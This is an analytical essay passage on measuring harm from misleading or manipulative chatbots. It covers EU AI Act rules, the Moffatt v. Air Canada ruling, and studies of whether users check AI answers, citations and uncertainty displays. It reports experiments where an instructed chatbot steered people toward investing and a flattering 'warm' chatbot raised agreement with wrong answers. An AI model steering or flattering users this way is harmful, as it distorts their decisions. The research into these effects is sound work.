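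Experiments with a control group suit the third requirement well. In finance, 62% of people invested their bonus after talking to the instructed chatbot, compared with 52% after reading the cards. So about 10 people in every 100 made a choice they would not have made with the cards, though nobody can tell which 10. That would make an individual complaint difficult, but it matters less for a regulator, since Article 5 also covers harm to groups.

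The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with other parts of the Act, uses a broader idea of manipulation. It lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, and describes it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior among large populations or powerful decision-makers. A change in belief can therefore matter under the Code before anyone acts on it. A developer assessing this risk needs to know how many people a model could influence, which an odds ratio doesn't show.

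If a chatbot changed how 1% of 10 million users voted in a referendum, the Code's description would plainly cover those 100,000 changed votes. It would be much harder to show that any one of those voters had suffered significant harm.

### A misstatement valued in dollars

Courts that compensate individuals start from the loss the person suffered. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a false answer from Air Canada's website chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

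The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance by the customer and a resulting loss. Nobody had to show that the chatbot or the airline meant to deceive. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal did not expect Moffatt to check one part of the airline's website against another.

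The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, based on the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. This compares Moffatt with a customer who got the discount, because an accurate answer would have given Moffatt the chance to apply for it before flying. In an experiment, the equivalent control condition would be a chatbot that answers accurately, rather than no chatbot. The damages did not cover the false belief itself, so if Moffatt had believed the chatbot but never bought a ticket, there would have been no loss to compensate.

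The same answer would probably not breach Article 5, because it seems to have been an error rather than a purposefully deceptive technique, and a few hundred dollars may not be significant harm. It would also fall below Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns harm on a severe scale. But an airline's chatbot could give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers, and the total loss could be large even though each claim was small.

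Valuing the finance experiment in the same way shows how far influence can be from loss. Participants in Britain and the United States who invested their whole bonus of £1 or $1 stood to double it if their strategy did well and to lose half if it did badly. The instructed chatbot led about 10 more people in every 100 to invest than the cards did. If each of them staked a full dollar, the average effect across all participants would be:

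if the strategy does badly = 0.10 × (−$0.50) = a loss of 5 cents per person

if the strategy does well = 0.10 × $1.00 = a gain of 10 cents per person

The odds ratio is 1.52 in both cases.

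## Whether people check what the AI tells them

Chatbot companies, unlike the tribunal in Moffatt's case, expect people to check what a chatbot tells them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) points out that the major platforms warn people that their models make mistakes. A misleading answer does little harm if the reader checks it and corrects the error in time, so the harm depends partly on how often people do this.

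### Four things called verification

Researchers use "verification" to mean four different things: people saying they would check an answer, saying they did check it, opening a source, and correcting the answer as a result. Only correcting the answer prevents harm, and it is the hardest of the four to observe.

Knor, Reiss and colleagues, in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, studied whether people intended to check AI search answers about the 2024 European elections. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of an example to see which ones affect people's responses. This method can show what makes people feel they ought to check, but people who say they intend to check may not do it.

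How often people say they have checked AI output depends heavily on the question. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively, and 11% never did. Some of those who said they always checked also admitted relying on AI summaries uncritically. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users, but only 14 said they always checked, and 39 said they never did.

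Americans are probably not 27 times less careful. The published American questionnaire asks separately about seven ways of checking, including consulting an expert and comparing several chatbots, and has no general question about how often people check. If "always" meant using all seven every time, hardly anyone would qualify. Wording can also raise the figures. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of respondents said they always verified factual content, but the question, "What kinds of outputs do you always verify?", was worded as if everyone always verifies something.

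Behavior logs suggest that people check much less. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. On every platform, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5, so they did not reveal that the students had left most of the sources unopened.

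The results from 12 students in a laboratory task can't be compared directly with surveys of everyday use, so they don't show that people exaggerate how often they check. A low click rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a student rarely checked answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer in a related test, so a student who checked every answer by opening one link would have a click rate of about 11%.

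In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants put ten questions of their own to a chatbot, and some received answers with citations. People checked 9.8% of the answers that had citations, and 42% of the people who received such answers checked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to check each answer, about 64% would have done so at least once (1 − 0.902¹⁰), so checking was concentrated among a minority. These figures are generous, because hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check.

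### Doubting, checking and relying

People usually check an answer only if they suspect it needs checking. Blanchard and colleagues point out that customers use an adviser backed by an organization, such as an airline's chatbot, to get something done, not to assess its accuracy. So they may never ask themselves whether an answer is true.

All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined skepticism. None examined both skepticism and verification, and most did not involve an organization's own chatbot. The review therefore offers a way to track reliance, verification and skepticism separately, but little evidence from anyone who has done it.

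Suppose customers receive 100 wrong answers from a company's chatbot. They doubt 40, check 20 of those, and find the error in 15. If they reject only those 15, over-reliance is 85%. The company can't tell from that figure alone that customers usually find the error when they check, or that they accept most of the wrong answers because they don't doubt them or don't bother to check. A clearer link to the relevant policy might help customers who doubt an answer but don't check it, though it would do little for those who never doubt it.

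### Who checks, and which answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, logged checking in more detail. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, click a button for a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Half the participants, chosen at random, got a warm chatbot that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" The rest got a neutral one.

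Whether participants checked depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 for none. Participants consulted some outside source on more than 60% of the questions, far more often than in Ding and colleagues' experiment. However, they had agreed to install tracking software, had a search button in front of them, and earned a small payment for accuracy, which can make people more careful.

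Participants in this experiment were about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one, so a high verification rate meant they spent a lot of effort confirming correct answers.

Knowledge of chatbots, measured by familiarity with terms such as "token" and "hallucination", did not predict checking either. But when the chatbot was wrong, a person one standard deviation above average in this knowledge had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly as a person with average knowledge. This knowledge would have appeared to offer no protection if the study had recorded only page visits.

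Yazan and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people are better at judging what they find. This fits the finding that these people were not detectably less likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. They may instead have been better at choosing among the three remaining options after rejecting the chatbot's answer.

The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on checking or accuracy, but it roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. Agreement can rise without accuracy falling because someone who rejects one wrong option may pick another. The estimated increase in the odds of agreeing was almost as large for right answers (1.9 times, compared with 2.1 for wrong ones) but narrowly missed significance. Yazan and colleagues emphasize that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but warmth may simply make people agree more, whether or not the chatbot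 is right.

People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to visit other websites. The researchers measured trust only at the end, though, so some people may have lost trust because they checked and found mistakes.

### When checking is worth the effort

A check is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

net value of checking = (chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided) − cost of checking

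Suppose a check takes two minutes, which the user values at C$1, and catches 90% of errors. For a trivial question, such as the year a film came out, assume the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and a mistake costs the user C$1 in embarrassment. For a serious question, such as Moffatt's about the bereavement fare, assume the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time. The mistake in that case cost C$650.88.

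film question: (0.10 × 0.90 × C$1) − C$1 = a loss of 91 cents

fare question: (0.05 × 0.90 × C$650.88) − C$1 = a gain of about C$28

Only the fare is worth checking, even though the film answer is twice as likely to be wrong. The fare would still be worth checking if the chatbot got fares wrong only once in 500 times. A quarter of the participants in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they decide whether to check based on the consequences of a mistake. One added that they check more when they don't know enough to judge the answer or when it seems illogical.

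Which answers people check can matter more than how many they check. In the next example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. Checking an answer takes two minutes and has an 80% chance of catching an error if there is one.

| User | Answers checked | Wrong answers among them | Errors caught | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 100 | 10 | 8 | 200 minutes |
| Checks at random | 40 | 4 | 3.2 | 80 minutes |
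| Checks doubtful answers | 15 | 8 | 6.4 | 30 minutes |

The third user has the lowest verification rate but catches twice as many errors as the second in less than half the time. A safeguard that made the third user check outputs the way the second does would raise the verification rate but also increase the harm.

Checking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, a cost that the simple formula leaves out. Suppose people who check correct 60% of the wrong answers but abandon 5% of the right ones because they find a bad source or misread a good one. The effect per 100 checks depends on how accurate the chatbot is:

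| Chatbot's accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| 95% | 3 | 4.75 | −1.75 |

Checking of this quality lowers accuracy once the chatbot is right more than about 92% of the time. The checking could still be worthwhile if it catches the dangerous errors.

Bad sources can mislead people who check. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online to evaluate false news made people 18–22% more likely to rate it as true. In Yazan and colleagues' own experiment, the number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict their accuracy. This is partly because the researchers chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results. For example, the chatbot sometimes said that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognize themselves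 in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins had done so five years earlier, but many web pages repeat the claim about elephants.

People who used other AI tools more scored higher overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting them as an alternative way to check. The evidence for this is weak. Using other AI tools predicted higher accuracy when the first chatbot was right, but not detectably when it was wrong. People also did no better on the questions for which they used these tools more than usual, so the higher scores may come from the kind of person who consults several AI tools rather than from the extra check.

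### Citations

Citations make answers easier to check, which should make checking more worthwhile. They also make an answer look better supported to people who never open them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, citations increased trust, and one citation increased it about as much as five. Trust rose even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from answers to other people's questions, though relevant citations increased it more.

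The extra trust seemed to disappear when people looked at random citations. They rated their trust in those answers at 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More generally, people gave lower trust ratings to answers they had checked. The researchers interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but some people may have become distrustful because of what they saw when they checked.

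An invented example shows why the verification rate matters here. Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers that have no citations. Adding citations raises this to 66% among people who don't check and lowers it to 20% among those who do:

if people check 10% of answers: over-reliance = (0.90 × 66%) + (0.10 × 20%) = about 61%

if people check 40% of answers: over-reliance = (0.60 × 66%) + (0.40 × 20%) = about 48%

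The same citations do slight harm at the lower rate and a lot of good at the higher one.

Ding and colleagues recorded trust but not whether people ended up with the right answer. According to Warren and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on an AI's answer, although they still accepted some wrong ones. People can open a source and still be misled, as the dermatology doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study were when citations seemed to support wrong answers.

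Showing the relevant excerpt beside a claim could make the claim easier to check. People whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred this to a bare link, which left them to search the page themselves. One said that they would click on a link but probably wouldn't do the extra work if they were in a rush. Counting clicks as checks would then include people who had verified nothing.

### Displays of uncertainty

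A chatbot could help people choose what to check by showing which parts of its answer are uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues tested how detailed such a display should be. They gave 192 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty display. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word. Everyone could click on the answer's links or search Google, and the researchers logged both.

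An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference from the group with no display. The paper's text gives checking rates for only two of the groups, but the other two did not differ detectably from the group with no display.

| | No display | Whole answer | Each reasoning step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | – | 31.8%* | – |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | – | 24.7%* | – |
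| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

The display for each reasoning step failed when judged by whether people checked what the AI told them. Villavicencio and colleagues warn that people may have used the display as a substitute for checking other sources. One person interviewed by Warren and colleagues similarly assumed that a highly confident AI must already have verified its answer.

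None of the displays made a detectable difference to accuracy, but the checks people skipped could still have been useful. With 48 people per group, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy was probably about 7 percentage points. If each link that people no longer clicked would have raised their chance of a right answer by 10 points, accuracy would have fallen by only 2.4 points, too little to detect.

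People who saw scores for each reasoning step may also have been better at choosing which answers to check. They searched on 33.9% of wrong answers but only 15.7% of right ones. Without a display, people searched on about 34% of answers, with no detectable difference between right and wrong. Most of the searches that the display eliminated may therefore have been unnecessary. This is tentative, because the researchers report a significant difference between the groups in how selectively they checked only for clicks on links, and their figures for links are inconsistent. The overall click rate they give, 31.8%, is higher than the rates for both right answers (11.8%) and wrong ones (20.4%).

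Shading individual words didn't reduce checking, but it raised agreement by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers. So it made people more willing to accept answers in general but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Other kinds of highlighting can have different effects. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

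All these displays depend on the model's confidence scores reflecting how likely it is to be wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used scores like those current systems produce, which are often too high even when the answer is wrong. A better-calibrated model might give better results. But people also need to be able to act on their doubts. One participant reported checking carefully by web search and being very confident, but got only half the questions right, no better than chance.

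Warren and colleagues tested simpler indicators on a much larger sample. They showed 5,151 American AI users an answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. This isn't evidence against the indicators, because people who know whether an answer is correct no longer need an estimate. The experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether the indicators led anyone to check an answer or correct a mistake.

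### Verification buttons

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a tool that looked up information for the user. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, and each person sent it one prompt from a prepared list. The assistant, whose style was either more or less conversational, always replied with misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

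The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four conditions: no verification option, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, an optional verification button, or a verification button they had to click before continuing. According to McVerry, nearly half of the people with the optional button clicked it. Trust fell only among people who clicked, whether or not they had a choice. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fits the usually weak results for general warnings.

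When clicking was optional, the people who clicked may have been more skeptical from the start, so comparing them with those who didn't may exaggerate the button's effect. The group required to click provides a fairer test. The click rate of nearly half comes from a single prompt to an unfamiliar assistant that people believed they were testing. People who use the same chatbot every day might click much less often.

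The experiment mainly measured how credible people found the information, not whether they reached the right answer or made a better decision. Because the assistant was always wrong, the experiment also can't show whether the button helped people tell correct information from incorrect information.

If the tool does help, whether the button should be optional or required depends on the value of each check. With an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, a required button would make people click through 19 correct answers for every wrong one, and they might soon start clicking without reading. A developer could instead require the click only for questions such as drug doses, where one missed error could do more harm than hundreds of unnecessary checks, and leave it optional for film trivia.
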